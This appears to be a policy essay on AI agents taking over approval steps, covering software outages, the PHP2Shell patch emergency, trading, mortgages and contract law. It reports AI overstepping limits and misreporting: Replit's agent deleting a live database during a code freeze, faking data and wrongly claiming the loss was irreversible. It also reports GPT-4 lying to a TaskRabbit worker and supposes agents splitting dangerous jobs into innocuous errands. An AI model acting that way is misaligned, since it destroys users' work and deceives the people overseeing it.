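In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs an online community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's AI agent. After nine days he told the agent to freeze the code. The agent then deleted the app's live database of business contacts, as Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*. It also made up data that hid the error.

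Lemkin believed the agent when it told him nobody could undo the deletion. But The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature covering database changes. Replit recovered the data, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

Replit began separating the databases that agents use during development from the ones customers rely on, and promised that a code freeze would hold in future, according to Tom's Hardware. These technical limits were probably a better remedy than a human approver. Lemkin had already refused permission, which had no effect because the agent still had access to the database.

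Amazon had a similar dispute over access. The Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, caused a 13-hour interruption to one of the company's cloud services in December 2025. Amazon blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the interruption affected only a cost-tracking tool in one of 39 regions (Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*). It also denied a second outage that the newspaper blamed on AI tools.

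The two accounts of the December incident are partly compatible, since an agent may have made a damaging change because an engineer had given it more access than it should have had. Amazon said it had since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Amazon described this requirement as a general precaution, but the requirement added a second person to the process, and Amazon announced no end date for it.

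### Amazon's 90 days

In March 2026, a faulty software release took down Amazon's shopping website and app for nearly six hours. Customers could not check out or see prices. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, devoted a staff meeting to this and other recent outages. In a briefing note, he told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on any AI-assisted change, according to the Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*.

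Amazon denies that this rule exists. It told Rogelberg (2026), for *‘Proceed with caution’*, that junior and mid-level engineers do not need such a sign-off. Accounts of AI's role also differ. According to a Financial Times report summarised by Fortune (2026), an early version of a document for the meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon acknowledges that one incident involved an AI tool but says that none involved code written by AI.

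Internal documents reported by Business Insider describe a different measure. Treadwell announced "temporary safety practices" that would add "controlled friction", or extra steps before a release, to about 335 systems that directly affect customers. The practices were to last 90 days, so they were due to end in June if they started in March.

Amazon probably slowed down releases on its most important systems for a limited time. The evidence for a lasting rule that senior engineers must approve AI-assisted work is much weaker. Amazon would have had little reason to set a 90-day limit if it expected to keep human approval for good, although it may have kept some of the steps afterwards.

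### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, companies had a reason to check changes less carefully, because attackers might exploit two flaws in PHP, the programming language that about 70 percent of websites run on. Researchers had found that the flaws could let an outsider take over a server without a password.

A PHP developer found the first signs of one flaw in 2024. Nobody knew how to exploit it at the time, and every possible fix risked breaking other software or slowing it down. The security team decided by consensus and struggled to choose a fix, so the work repeatedly stalled. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay "a structural failure", caused partly by how the team made decisions and partly by its lack of resources.

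On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif reported a working attack it had developed with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The fix changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code (Pearlman, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). The developers had about ten weeks to write and test the fix in secret and supply it to the largest web hosts.

Details of the flaws leaked on 20 October, two days before the planned release, when their reference numbers appeared online and Calif accidentally published a video of its attack. The next morning, another company published software that contained the fix, and the PHP project released the fix to everyone later that day. According to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, the first attempted attacks had come on 17 October, and mass activity began shortly after the release.

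A published fix helps attackers because they can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. AI makes the comparison faster. Goldstein, who ran technology for the city of Chicago and later for a hedge fund, used to let a patch "bake in", which meant waiting to see whether it broke anything at other organisations. He thinks companies no longer have time for this.

Suppose a break-in would cost a company $5 million and an outage from a bad security fix would cost $1 million. If staff test the fix for a week, the chance of an outage falls from 5 percent to 1 percent, which cuts the expected loss by $40,000. If attackers have a 0.01 percent chance of getting in on any given day, a week's delay adds about $3,500 in expected losses, so the company should test. If the daily chance is 1 percent, the delay adds roughly $340,000, and the company should install the fix at once. The staff's testing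 is equally effective in both cases, but it takes too long in the second.

The emergency ended better than many people had feared. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, credits the weeks of secret preparation with preventing a wave of mass hacks. Attackers still compromised 24 firewalls and got inside a network linked to the US government, according to Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*. In November, the project had to repair its original fix, which was incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

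The PHP security team uses AI to help test security reports and group those with the same cause, but "a person makes every call and works on every patch", according to *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026). A team member reads each report and tries to reproduce the problem before judging it. Between July and October, the team published 15 genuine flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

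The team is also changing how it makes decisions so that a majority can choose a fix, which will make it harder for one doubtful developer to hold up an urgent repair. This speeds up the process while leaving the decision to people rather than an agent.

### The outages of November 2026

Three weeks after the PHP emergency, a series of large systems failed within six days. Microsoft's email service went down on 12 November. The next day, the US aviation regulator stopped departures nationwide for about four hours. Customers of several large banks then had trouble reaching their accounts, United Airlines delayed flights, and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) failed.

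At first many people suspected an attack or a rogue AI. Officials said there was no sign of a coordinated cyberattack. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team said badly installed security patches had contributed to the bank and NSA outages (Forlini, 2026, *'A failure of implementation'*). Bank of America's chief executive also attributed the banks' problems to security patching in response to AI (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). Forlini did not link the airline disruption to patches. The explanations given by the organisations involved in the November outages included a router installation and a disaster-recovery test.

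*Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) describes the causes of the banks' outages as unclear too, with rushed patching a likely factor. Emergency patches now often go into core systems within hours, without full testing.

The number of patches alone makes failures more likely. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Suppose each fix has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking something important at a bank. With 60 fixes a month, the chance of at least one breakage is

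1 − 0.999⁶⁰ ≈ 6 percent

With 1,200 fixes, it is about 70 percent, even if the bank's staff test each one as carefully as before. The real figures depend on which products a bank uses and how Microsoft combines the fixes. But to get back to its old failure rate, a bank would have to test each fix far more thoroughly, and it has less time to do so.

The security company VulnCheck counted 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws in 2026 and found that attackers had exploited 1,363 of them, about one in 73. If banks could tell in advance which flaws attackers would use, they could rush those fixes and test the others properly.

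In the short run, the surge has created work for people. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to fix flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos model, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff. But Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the person approving a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". More approvers would not solve that problem unless they had a good map of the bank's systems.

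Experts also disagree about how long the pressure will last. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance expects the number of newly found flaws to peak and then fall as companies repair their old software. If he is right, companies could return to slower releases in a few years. Otherwise, they will have a lasting reason to automate the checks as well as the repairs.

Regulators are pushing for speed as well. In May, the European Central Bank told eurozone banks to fix flaws faster because of AI, according to *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026). After the November outages, the US bank regulator asked lenders about the impact and what they had told their customers.

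### Microsoft's one-hour target

Microsoft's outage had a different cause from the one experts suspect at the banks. According to the company's *Post Incident Report* (2026), a defect had been in its software since July but caused no widespread failure until planned maintenance, redirected traffic and peak demand coincided. A staged release could easily miss such a defect, because the first few servers would never face all three conditions together. Microsoft said AI agents were not involved.

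Microsoft responded to the outage with a programme called Code Red. The Jerusalem Post's *Microsoft declares 'Code Red' after historic outage, internal memos show* describes internal memos that set a target of resolving future incidents worldwide within an hour. During the outage, engineers had exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 chats. Microsoft plans to use AI agents to help them diagnose faults faster.

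One urgent fix took five to six days to reach every server, a delay criticized in a memo from earlier in November. For the most urgent security problems, Microsoft wants to go from detection to safe worldwide release within an hour. An engineer could still approve the release, but would have to read the fix, check the test results and watch the first servers within that hour. The target would be much easier to meet if agents did most of this and the engineer stepped in only when they disagreed.

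| Case | Main response | Human approval afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Separate databases and a firmer code freeze | No new approver announced |
| Amazon's cloud service, December 2025 | Tighter access to live systems | Peer review, with no end date announced |
| Amazon's shop, March 2026 | Extra steps on about 335 systems | 90 days of extra steps, and a reported sign-off rule that Amazon denies |
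| PHP, October 2026 | More security staff and majority decisions | People had kept it throughout |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | One-hour targets and agents for diagnosis | No new approver announced |

Failures have therefore led to a mix of temporary friction, better technical limits and more automation. Only Amazon clearly added human steps, and of those only peer review had no end date. Goldstein goes further and wants a person who understands the system to sign off whatever goes into production, partly because an agent may skip a step to deliver the answer it was asked for.

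### What a rollback can undo

A simple formula shows why companies can delegate software changes more readily than work on physical equipment:

loss = r × (t₁ + t₂) + K

Here r is the damage per hour, t₁ is the time it takes to notice a mistake, t₂ is the time it takes to undo it, and K is the damage that nobody can undo. If the online shop loses $3,000 an hour from wrong delivery charges and corrects them in ten minutes, the mistake costs $500. A reviewer who costs $60 an hour would have to catch at least one such mistake about every eight hours of reading to be worth the money.

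Some software changes have a large K. A company cannot take back customer data that it has leaked, or easily recover money that it has sent to a fraudster. Security patches are also hard to undo safely, because going back to the old version reopens the flaw. Rollback is therefore least useful for urgent patches, which companies have the least time to test.

Undoing a change can also take much longer than expected. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update within 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand, which took days.

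Changes to a telecoms network can be reversed almost like ordinary software changes. Software already moves traffic between routes and adjusts antennas within preset limits. But in July 2022, staff at the Canadian company Rogers removed a filter from some of its routers during an upgrade and overloaded the core of the network. More than 12 million customers lost service, which took about 26 hours to restore. The engineers struggled to reverse the change because they relied on the same network to reach the routers.

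According to a review by the consultancy Xona Partners for Canada's telecoms regulator, Rogers first rated the upgrade as high-risk, but an algorithm lowered the rating to low after the first stages went well. The change that caused the outage therefore received less scrutiny. An agent with a good record could likewise earn looser limits just before it attempts something harder.

On a power grid, software adjusts generators every few seconds and relays disconnect a damaged line in a fraction of a second, too fast for a person to approve each action. Control room operators make slower decisions, such as cutting power to one district to keep the rest of the grid running. If they make a mistake and a region loses power, they cannot simply restore the previous settings, because power stations have to restart in a careful order over many hours.

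Operators also depend on what the software shows them. Before the North American blackout of August 2003, which affected about 50 million people, the alarm system at an Ohio utility failed silently. The utility's operators had full authority to act, but for more than an hour they did not realise that their lines were in trouble.

Commissioning a new plant leaves the least room for error. When the engineer tests the factory's battery, an agent could compare thousands of temperature and voltage readings with the expected values, probably better than the engineer could. Someone still has to check that the cables are tight and the emergency stop works. If a loose cable starts a fire during the test, the damage can't be reversed the way a software update can. The factory can use a staged release, charging the battery to 10 percent before 50 percent, but each stage takes hours and needs people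 on site.

### People who take instructions from an agent

An AI agent can hire people for physical tasks it can't do itself. RentAHuman, a website that opened in early 2026, lets AI agents find people and pay them for errands such as collecting a parcel or photographing a building. In Andon Labs' shops, an agent similarly directs staff who do the physical work. In both cases a person carries out the last step, but that person may not be much of a check on the agent.

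The incident that Amazon acknowledges shows why. An AI tool gave an engineer wrong advice that it had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer was a trained professional and entitled to refuse the advice, but followed it and carried the mistake into the live system.

A hired stranger knows much less. In 2023, researchers tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could get a worker on the errands website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle that keeps bots out of websites. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. The worker had no way to check this and solved the puzzle.

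An agent could also divide a dangerous job into harmless-looking errands. One person buys a chemical, a second delivers it, and a third pours it into a tank. People have already used others in this way. In 2017, two women killed Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, by smearing poison on his face at Kuala Lumpur airport. They said they thought they were taking part in a television prank.

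A person who carries out an agent's instructions can act as a check if they understand what the task is for, can recognise a dangerous one, and can stop it by refusing. If an agent asks an electrician to bypass a battery's safety cut-off, the electrician would probably meet the first two conditions. But if they refuse, the agent can offer the job to another electrician, who may never hear about the refusal. By contrast, a town inspector who withholds approval stops the whole project. Hiring websites could make workers' refusals more effective by recording them and showing them to the next worker, but they would lose some business by doing so.

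Safety proposals that leave action to people have a serious weakness. A design-only AI system could technically comply with its restriction while a second system split its design into small tasks and paid strangers to do them.

### Records that would settle it

We cannot yet tell from public incident databases whether failures reverse the handover. The databases depend heavily on news reports, and companies have good reasons to dispute or hide what happened. Entries can also be wrong about basic facts. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to permanent data loss, although Replit recovered the data. The AI Incident Database collects press coverage of the same event, such as The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025). This coverage is useful for finding out what went wrong, but not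 for tracking a company's approval rules a year later.

Companies already hold better evidence in the approval records of their release software. A regulator could collect these records from companies that had a serious failure and from similar companies that did not. For each company, it would calculate the share of changes that went live without a person's approval, just before the failure and again a year later. The effect of a failure would be

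effect = (change in share after a failure) − (change in share at similar companies)

Suppose the share at companies with a failure falls from 40 percent to 15 percent in the first month and recovers to 45 percent after a year, while at the other companies it rises from 40 to 50 percent. The effect after a year is then −5 percentage points, so the failures slightly delayed the handover but did not reverse it. If the share were still 15 percent after a year, the failures would have reversed the handover for at least that year.

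The regulator should count failures caused by agents separately from other failures, since a company has less reason to restrict its agents after a faulty router installation than after an agent's mistake. It should also compare failures per 1,000 changes with and without human approval. The changes compared should carry similar risk, because agents could look safer than people if companies give them the easy changes. The US bank regulator was already questioning lenders in November and could begin by collecting these figures from banks.

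## Whether competition is what drives the handover

A company that stops requiring a person's approval may be responding to a faster rival. It may also be trying to cut costs, coping with a lack of reviewers, copying other firms or obeying a government order. These causes are hard to tell apart, as a simple calculation shows.

### What an approval step is worth

Dropping an approval step saves a firm money when

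w + d·v > Δp·L·s

The left side is the cost of keeping the review. The reviewer costs w, the review takes d days, and each day of delay costs the firm v. The right side is the expected loss the review prevents. Without the review, the chance of a serious mistake rises by Δp. The mistake would cost L in total, and the firm would bear a share s of that.

Suppose a mistake on a $50 million equipment contract would cost the firm the whole sum. A review costs $20,000 and takes 10 days, and each day of delay costs the firm $30,000. The review lowers the chance of a mistake by 1 percentage point. It therefore costs $320,000 in total and prevents an expected loss of $500,000, so the firm keeps it. If a faster rival starts winning orders while the firm waits, each day of delay might cost $60,000. The review would then cost $620,000, and the firm would drop it.

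| Situation | Cost of keeping the step | Loss it saves the firm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $320,000 | $500,000 | Keep |
| A rival doubles the value of a day | $620,000 | $500,000 | Drop |
| A shortage of reviewers doubles the wait to 20 days | $620,000 | $500,000 | Drop |
| A better agent halves the added risk to 0.5% | $320,000 | $250,000 | Drop |
| Others bear half the loss | $320,000 | $250,000 | Drop |
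| A rival doubles the value of a day, and the firm cuts the review to 7 days | $440,000 | $500,000 | Keep |

A staff shortage can have the same effect as a rival, so an outsider who sees only that the firm dropped the step cannot tell which caused it. The reviewer's pay hardly matters on a contract this large, because it would have to exceed $200,000 before the firm dropped the step for that reason alone. On a $500 order it would matter a great deal, so ordinary cost cutting probably explains much of the handover of small purchases. The last row shows that a firm under pressure can also keep its reviewer and make the review faster.

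Liability affects s, the share of the loss that the firm bears. If half the loss would fall on neighbours, customers or taxpayers, the firm gains $70,000 by dropping the step, but the others lose an expected $250,000, for a net loss of $180,000. In this example, the firm keeps the step only if it bears at least 64 percent of the loss. Even if the law requires firms to pay in full, a company with $10 million in assets cannot pay for $50 million of damage, so its share can't exceed 20 percent unless it has insurance.

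Competition can make firms drop the step too early even when they are fully liable. If the extra $30,000 a day consists of orders that would otherwise go to the rival, the firm gains only what the rival loses. Customers may benefit a little from quicker delivery, but otherwise a day's delay costs society no more than before. The firm therefore has good reason to drop a step that is still worth keeping for society as a whole.

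### Why firms adopt AI

Surveys of motives give conflicting answers. Tech.co, a trade website, surveyed more than 1,000 executives and managers for its *Study*, and 58 percent of businesses using AI said they had started because of pressure from competitors. But the survey asked where the pressure to adopt AI was coming from, which presumes that there was some. The US Census Bureau (2025) found that firms' most common reason for adopting AI between 2020 and 2022, cited by 45.8 percent, was to improve the quality or reliability of their processes. That answer doesn't rule out competition, because a firm might want better processes because its rivals have them.

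Some firms use AI mainly to cut labour costs. They hire fewer workers and lay off more than other firms that use AI, according to a European Central Bank study reported in Cyprus Mail's *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe, ECB study finds* (2026).

There is also some evidence that firms adopt AI because it is fashionable. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69 percent of firms use AI. Yet nine in ten executives reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years. Firms may be following a trend, or they may be investing early in something they expect to pay off later, but in either case visible results were not the reason most of them adopted AI.

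### Experiments with news about rivals

Randomised experiments are better evidence than stated motives. In late 2025, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, in *Innovation without borders*, asked 3,316 firms in 12 European Union countries what share of similar firms had invested in AI. The firms guessed too low, by an average of 14 percentage points for their own country. The researchers then gave half of them the true figures for similar firms in their own country and in Germany, France and Italy.

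Firms that received the figures planned to devote 10.1 percent of their investment over the next year to AI, compared with 8.3 percent for the others. A firm raised its own planned AI share by 0.57 points for each percentage point it added to its estimate of how many domestic competitors would invest. News about foreign firms had no significant effect.

Firms may have responded because they feared falling behind, or because they inferred that a technology is more likely to be useful if similar companies are paying for it. If fear is the main reason, the effect should be stronger where competition is stronger. The effect was 0.80 points in less concentrated markets and 0.42 in more concentrated ones, and it was larger for small firms than for large ones. Baumann and colleagues treat these comparisons as only suggestive, because the news changed beliefs too little in some groups to give reliable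 estimates.

An earlier experiment by an overlapping team suggests the opposite. In *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) gave similar information to half of about 3,000 Italian firms in a Bank of Italy survey. The information raised the share planning to adopt robots by 6.7 percentage points but did not significantly change plans to adopt AI. According to UCLA Anderson Review, about half the firms already expected to adopt AI by 2027, which left fewer to persuade. The effect on robots was, if anything, larger in more concentrated markets, though the difference could be due to chance.

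Both experiments measured plans. In *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, Menkhoff (2025) gave firms in Germany information about AI's productivity gains and about adoption in their industry, then followed them over time. Where the survey respondent had the authority to decide, firms that had become more optimistic about AI were more likely to have adopted it a year later. After learning how many competitors used AI, firms that already used it cut their prices, which looks like a response to competition. Firms that had not yet adopted it became more optimistic about their own business, which looks more like learning from competitors than fear of them.

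Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared AI adoption across 24 industries in 15 EU countries from 2021 to 2025. They measured rules that limit competition among suppliers of energy, transport, communications and business services, and how heavily each industry depends on those suppliers. AI adoption was about 0.10 standard deviations lower where an industry's exposure to these rules was one standard deviation higher. A one standard deviation difference in digital skills and training was associated with a difference in adoption about twice as large. In the data for 2025 alone, the link with supplier competition was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The measure leaves out competition between the adopting firms, so it provides little evidence on whether a firm adopts AI because it fears its rivals.

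The competition view also holds only if firms that hold out fall behind. Among the large American companies in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), those in the early stages of adopting AI were 1 to 3 percent less profitable than companies that did not use it, while those that had embedded it deeply were about 6 percent more profitable. Only 5.7 percent of firms had reached that stage by 2025. Profitable companies can afford more ambitious projects, so the 6 percent difference may partly reflect which firms adopt AI rather than the effect of adopting it. According to *Competition in the age of AI* (2026), a paper on the OECD's website, firms that adopted older, non-generative kinds of AI did not gain significant market power.

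Competition therefore probably speeds up the adoption of AI, at least between firms in the same country. But none of these studies recorded whether a firm removed an approval step.

### How trading lost its floor

Financial markets went through a similar change decades ago. In the early 1990s, most trading in futures on German government bonds took place on the floor of LIFFE, a London exchange where traders shouted prices at each other. A German exchange, the DTB, began offering the same kind of contract on screens in 1990. For years it remained the smaller market, because traders prefer to trade where others do. The DTB overtook LIFFE around the start of 1998, and by the end of that year it had nearly all the business. LIFFE moved to screens too and closed its trading pits by the end of 2000.

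This is one of the clearest historical cases of competition removing people. An exchange that relied on people lost its most important product to one that didn't, and then copied its rival. For seven years the trading floor seemed able to survive, and then the change took little more than a year. A forecaster who looked only at market shares in 1996 would not have predicted the change.

A rule that US regulators adopted in 2005 helped move trading in New York from people to computers. It generally stopped exchanges from executing trades at a worse price than another exchange was displaying. The rule protected only prices that a computer could accept immediately, so exchanges no longer had to wait for a quote that a person handled. The New York Stock Exchange executed about 79 percent of trading in its own listed shares in January 2005 and about 25 percent in October 2009, even though it automated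 much of its trading in between. The average time to complete a small order fell from 10.1 seconds to 0.7.

Trading also had advantages that most purchasing lacks. One bond future is identical to the next, and the buyer knows at once what it paid. The freight and packaging orders that suppliers' agents already price by formula are similar in these ways, but a battery contract with a ten-year warranty is not.

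On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, in what became known as the flash crash. Exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades. Regulators introduced automatic pauses for shares whose prices moved too fast, and required brokers to check orders automatically before sending them to an exchange. Those checks failed at Knight Capital in August 2012, when faulty software lost the firm more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Regulators fined Knight but did not require a person to approve each trade. The checks that returned were mostly limits and pauses, and people investigated afterwards.

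### Mortgages approved by software

Until the mid-1990s, an American mortgage application usually went to an underwriter, who read the applicant's pay slips and credit record and decided whether the loan was safe enough. Many lenders then sold the loan to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, two companies that Congress had created to buy mortgages. In 1995, Freddie Mac introduced Loan Prospector, a program that assessed a loan's risk from data the lender entered. It reviewed 38,248 loans that year, 2.07 million in 1998 and 9.5 million in 2003, according to Mortgage Daily's *9.5 Million Loans Underwritten by Loan Prospector in 2003*.

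Automation spread more slowly among loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA). Automated systems underwrote 29.9 percent of them in 2000, and officials expected 40 percent the next year, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *AU Systems Take Hold in Government Market*. By 2023, the systems of Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the FHA assessed over 80 percent of loans to people buying a single-family home to live in.

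Lenders competed for borrowers who wanted a quick answer, but two other causes were at least as important. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac dominated the market for buying loans, so once they accepted the software's assessment, a lender had little reason to pay for a separate one. The existing staff also had too much work. From 2001 to 2003, the industry handled three times the loan volume of the refinancing boom of the early 1990s, and a Freddie Mac vice president credited technology with making this possible. In the calculation, a long queue raised d.

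Automating underwriting and loosening its standards turned out to be separate decisions. Fannie Mae's early software mostly applied the rules that human underwriters already used, whereas Freddie Mac's software, Loan Prospector, came with new rules based on statistics. In *Financial Technology and the 1990s Housing Boom*, Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2024) used this difference to separate the effect of automation from the effect of the new rules. They found that Loan Prospector increased the share of loans that were large relative to the borrower's income by around 30 percent, and that the new rules set off an early housing boom in places where lenders adopted it first. As with Bakersfield's solar permits, one change to the software affected every application it assessed.

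After the 2008 financial crisis, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac made lenders buy back billions of dollars of loans that did not meet the rules, which raised the lenders' share of the loss. Congress required lenders to verify that borrowers could afford to repay, a rule that took effect in 2014. Lenders also have staff re-examine a sample of loans after closing, and human underwriters still handle applications that the software will not approve. As in trading, the checks came back in a different form, but lenders did not go back to having a person read every file.

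### Automate, charge or cap

Cheap applications put pressure on reviewers even if no rival does. Suppose a grant is worth $100,000 and an applicant has a 2 percent chance of winning it, for an expected gain of $2,000. Applying is not worthwhile if writing the application costs $5,000, but it is if AI cuts the cost to $500. When many people apply for this reason, the reviewing office can hire more reviewers, let software do more of the reviewing, charge enough to discourage weak applications (at least $1,500 in this example), or limit how many each applicant may submit.

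The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, chose to limit applications after AI tools enabled some lead researchers to submit more than 40, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2025). Since 25 September 2025, the NIH has accepted no more than six a year from each lead researcher, except for training and conference grants, according to Ohio State University's *Annual limit on applications and AI use in grant proposals*. Few researchers had been submitting more than six, so the limit affects the small number who were creating a disproportionate amount of work. The University of California, San Francisco also requires its applicants to certify that AI did not substantially develop the proposal, according to its *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*.

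STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has used all three options for its 2027 meeting. Each author may appear on at most five papers, and reviewers may use AI to check proofs and earlier work, provided it supports their own judgement. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers adopted these policies because AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them, and they feared receiving too many papers to discuss properly.

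STOC requires an author to appear in a 20 to 30 minute video explaining the paper. AI may help with the slides but may not give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, according to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*. Making the video takes honest authors an afternoon, and the requirement makes it harder to submit a paper that nobody involved understands. In Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow welcomes the added effort, but worries that the videos may hurt authors who are not native English speakers and that the submission limit may hurt students whose supervisors write many papers.

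STOC had received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years and expected between 1,200 and 1,600. It lists 1,665 submissions. A limit on papers per author does not limit the number of authors, and nobody knows how many papers STOC would have received without its limit. The machine-learning conference ICLR tried to deal with this by allowing only one paper from each author who had never published at a major conference in the field, and up to 20 from each of the others. It still received about 60,000 submissions, three times as many as the year before.

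These cases count against the claim that reviewers have to hand their decisions to AI once applicants automate. NIH and STOC both kept people making the judgements and restricted applicants instead. They can do this because they have a fixed amount to give away. NIH loses very little by turning away a seventh application, whereas a town that refused to read a builder's seventh application might lose the houses. Permit offices could more easily charge by the hour of review, and many already charge fees. A company inviting bids can invite only five suppliers.

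### What pushes a government

The approval calculation is different for an agency that issues permits, because the applicant bears the delay. For the official, v is close to zero, but a mistake may still bring blame. Officials therefore tend to keep steps that do the public more harm than good, just as firms tend to drop steps that protect others. Without outside pressure, an agency with no rival would hand over its decisions slowly.

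Political leaders can change that by making delay a problem for the agency. Trump's order to cap the fees that the US nuclear regulator can recover does this directly. Staff cuts have a similar effect by lengthening queues, as at the FDA. Albania's government wanted to remove officials because it did not trust them. In each of these cases an identifiable person gave the order and a successor could withdraw it, whereas a firm whose rivals have all dropped a step has nobody to appeal to.

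Rivalry between states comes closest to competition in a market. In the spring of 2020, governments bid against each other for the same masks and gowns, and a day's delay could lose a shipment to another country. Britain awarded many contracts without a competitive tender. Its health department spent £12.1 billion on protective equipment in the 2020–21 financial year and wrote off £8.7 billion of it, though more than half of the write-off reflected a later fall in prices. In 2022 the High Court ruled that a priority lane for suppliers recommended by ministers, politicians and officials had been unlawful. People made all these purchases, but the episode shows how quickly a government will drop its checks when it thinks others are about to get ahead. The same could happen with weapons or AI data centres, and officials who exaggerate the harm from a day's delay rarely face consequences.

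States also compete for business by relaxing their rules. This works best when a company can move on paper. A shipowner can register a vessel in Panama or Liberia without ever sailing there, and much of the world's fleet is registered in those two countries. In response, European countries agreed in 1982 to inspect foreign ships in their ports whatever flag they flew. The owner of the factory's battery has much less choice of regulator, because the battery needs a permit from the town where it will stand. Drug companies are somewhere in between. They can run early trials in Australia, where most trials can begin once an ethics committee has approved them and the company has notified the regulator, but they still need the FDA's approval to sell the drug in the United States.

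Australia's example also shows that a country can attract companies with a faster process in which people still decide. Rivalry between states pushes governments to shorten reviews. Whether they hand the decision to AI depends on whether they can find a way for people to make it faster.

### Separating competition from its alternatives

A central bank could settle much of this by repeating the European experiment with a better measure of the outcome. It would randomly assign several thousand firms to three groups. The first would receive no information. The second would learn how much similar firms in a distant market, where they do not compete, let agents spend without approval. The third would learn the same about their direct rivals. The bank would choose distant firms and rivals with similar limits to keep the comparison fair. A year later, it would check purchasing records to see whether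 the firms had raised their own limits.

Suppose the limits rise by 10 percent in the first group, 25 percent in the second and 40 percent in the third. The 10 percent would reflect everything already happening, such as better agents, staff shortages and pressure on costs. Learning what other firms had found safe would account for another 15 points, and competition for the last 15. If the second and third groups raised their limits equally, firms would be copying each other, but competition would have had no added effect. The bank should also record unfilled purchasing jobs, because limits that rise only at firms that cannot fill those jobs would point to a staff shortage.

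The same records could test whether firms that keep their approvers lose business to competitors. The bank would compare firms that sold similar products and had similar costs at the start, but differed in whether a person approved their large contracts. If the firms with approvers lost market share over the next three years, after accounting for the other firms' losses from bad contracts, that would be the evidence the competition view most lacks. If they kept their share, competition would not explain why other firms removed their approvers.

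## Rules that require a named person, and whether that person checks

Contract law in most of the United States has let software make binding deals for about 25 years, so a company there doesn't need a new law to let its AI agents buy without approval. The legal obstacles are other rules that reserve particular steps for a contracting officer, an engineer or another named person. Governments have mostly kept those rules, though some are loosening the controls around them. The rules protect much less if the named person signs without checking, and there is good evidence that this often happens.

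### Contracts that no person has read

Suppose the factory's purchasing agent orders pallets from a supplier's sales agent late on a Sunday, and nobody at either company sees the order until Monday. The order can still be a contract under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 states have adopted, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. *Section 14* of the Massachusetts version lets two electronic agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions".

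New York, where the factory stands, is the exception, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 fills most of the gap by protecting contracts made by electronic agents, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the company it binds.

In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting without a vote. The law, written by the UN trade law commission UNCITRAL, has no force until a country enacts it. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a separate Commonwealth model law that aims to help member countries adopt the UN's newer texts. The UN law covers "deterministic or non-deterministic" systems, so it includes AI models that may give different answers to the same message. Under the UN law, courts may not reject a contract solely because no person reviewed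 it. Unless the parties agree otherwise, an automated system's action counts as the action of whoever uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected.

An optional article lets the user avoid an agent's unexpected action in limited cases. Suppose the factory's agent orders 40,000 pallets at $20 each instead of the usual 400. The factory could avoid paying the $800,000 if it could not reasonably have expected the order and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the factory did not expect it. A supplier that has sold the factory 400 pallets a year for a decade probably should have known. But if the agent merely agrees to $23 a pallet instead of $20, the factory has to pay.

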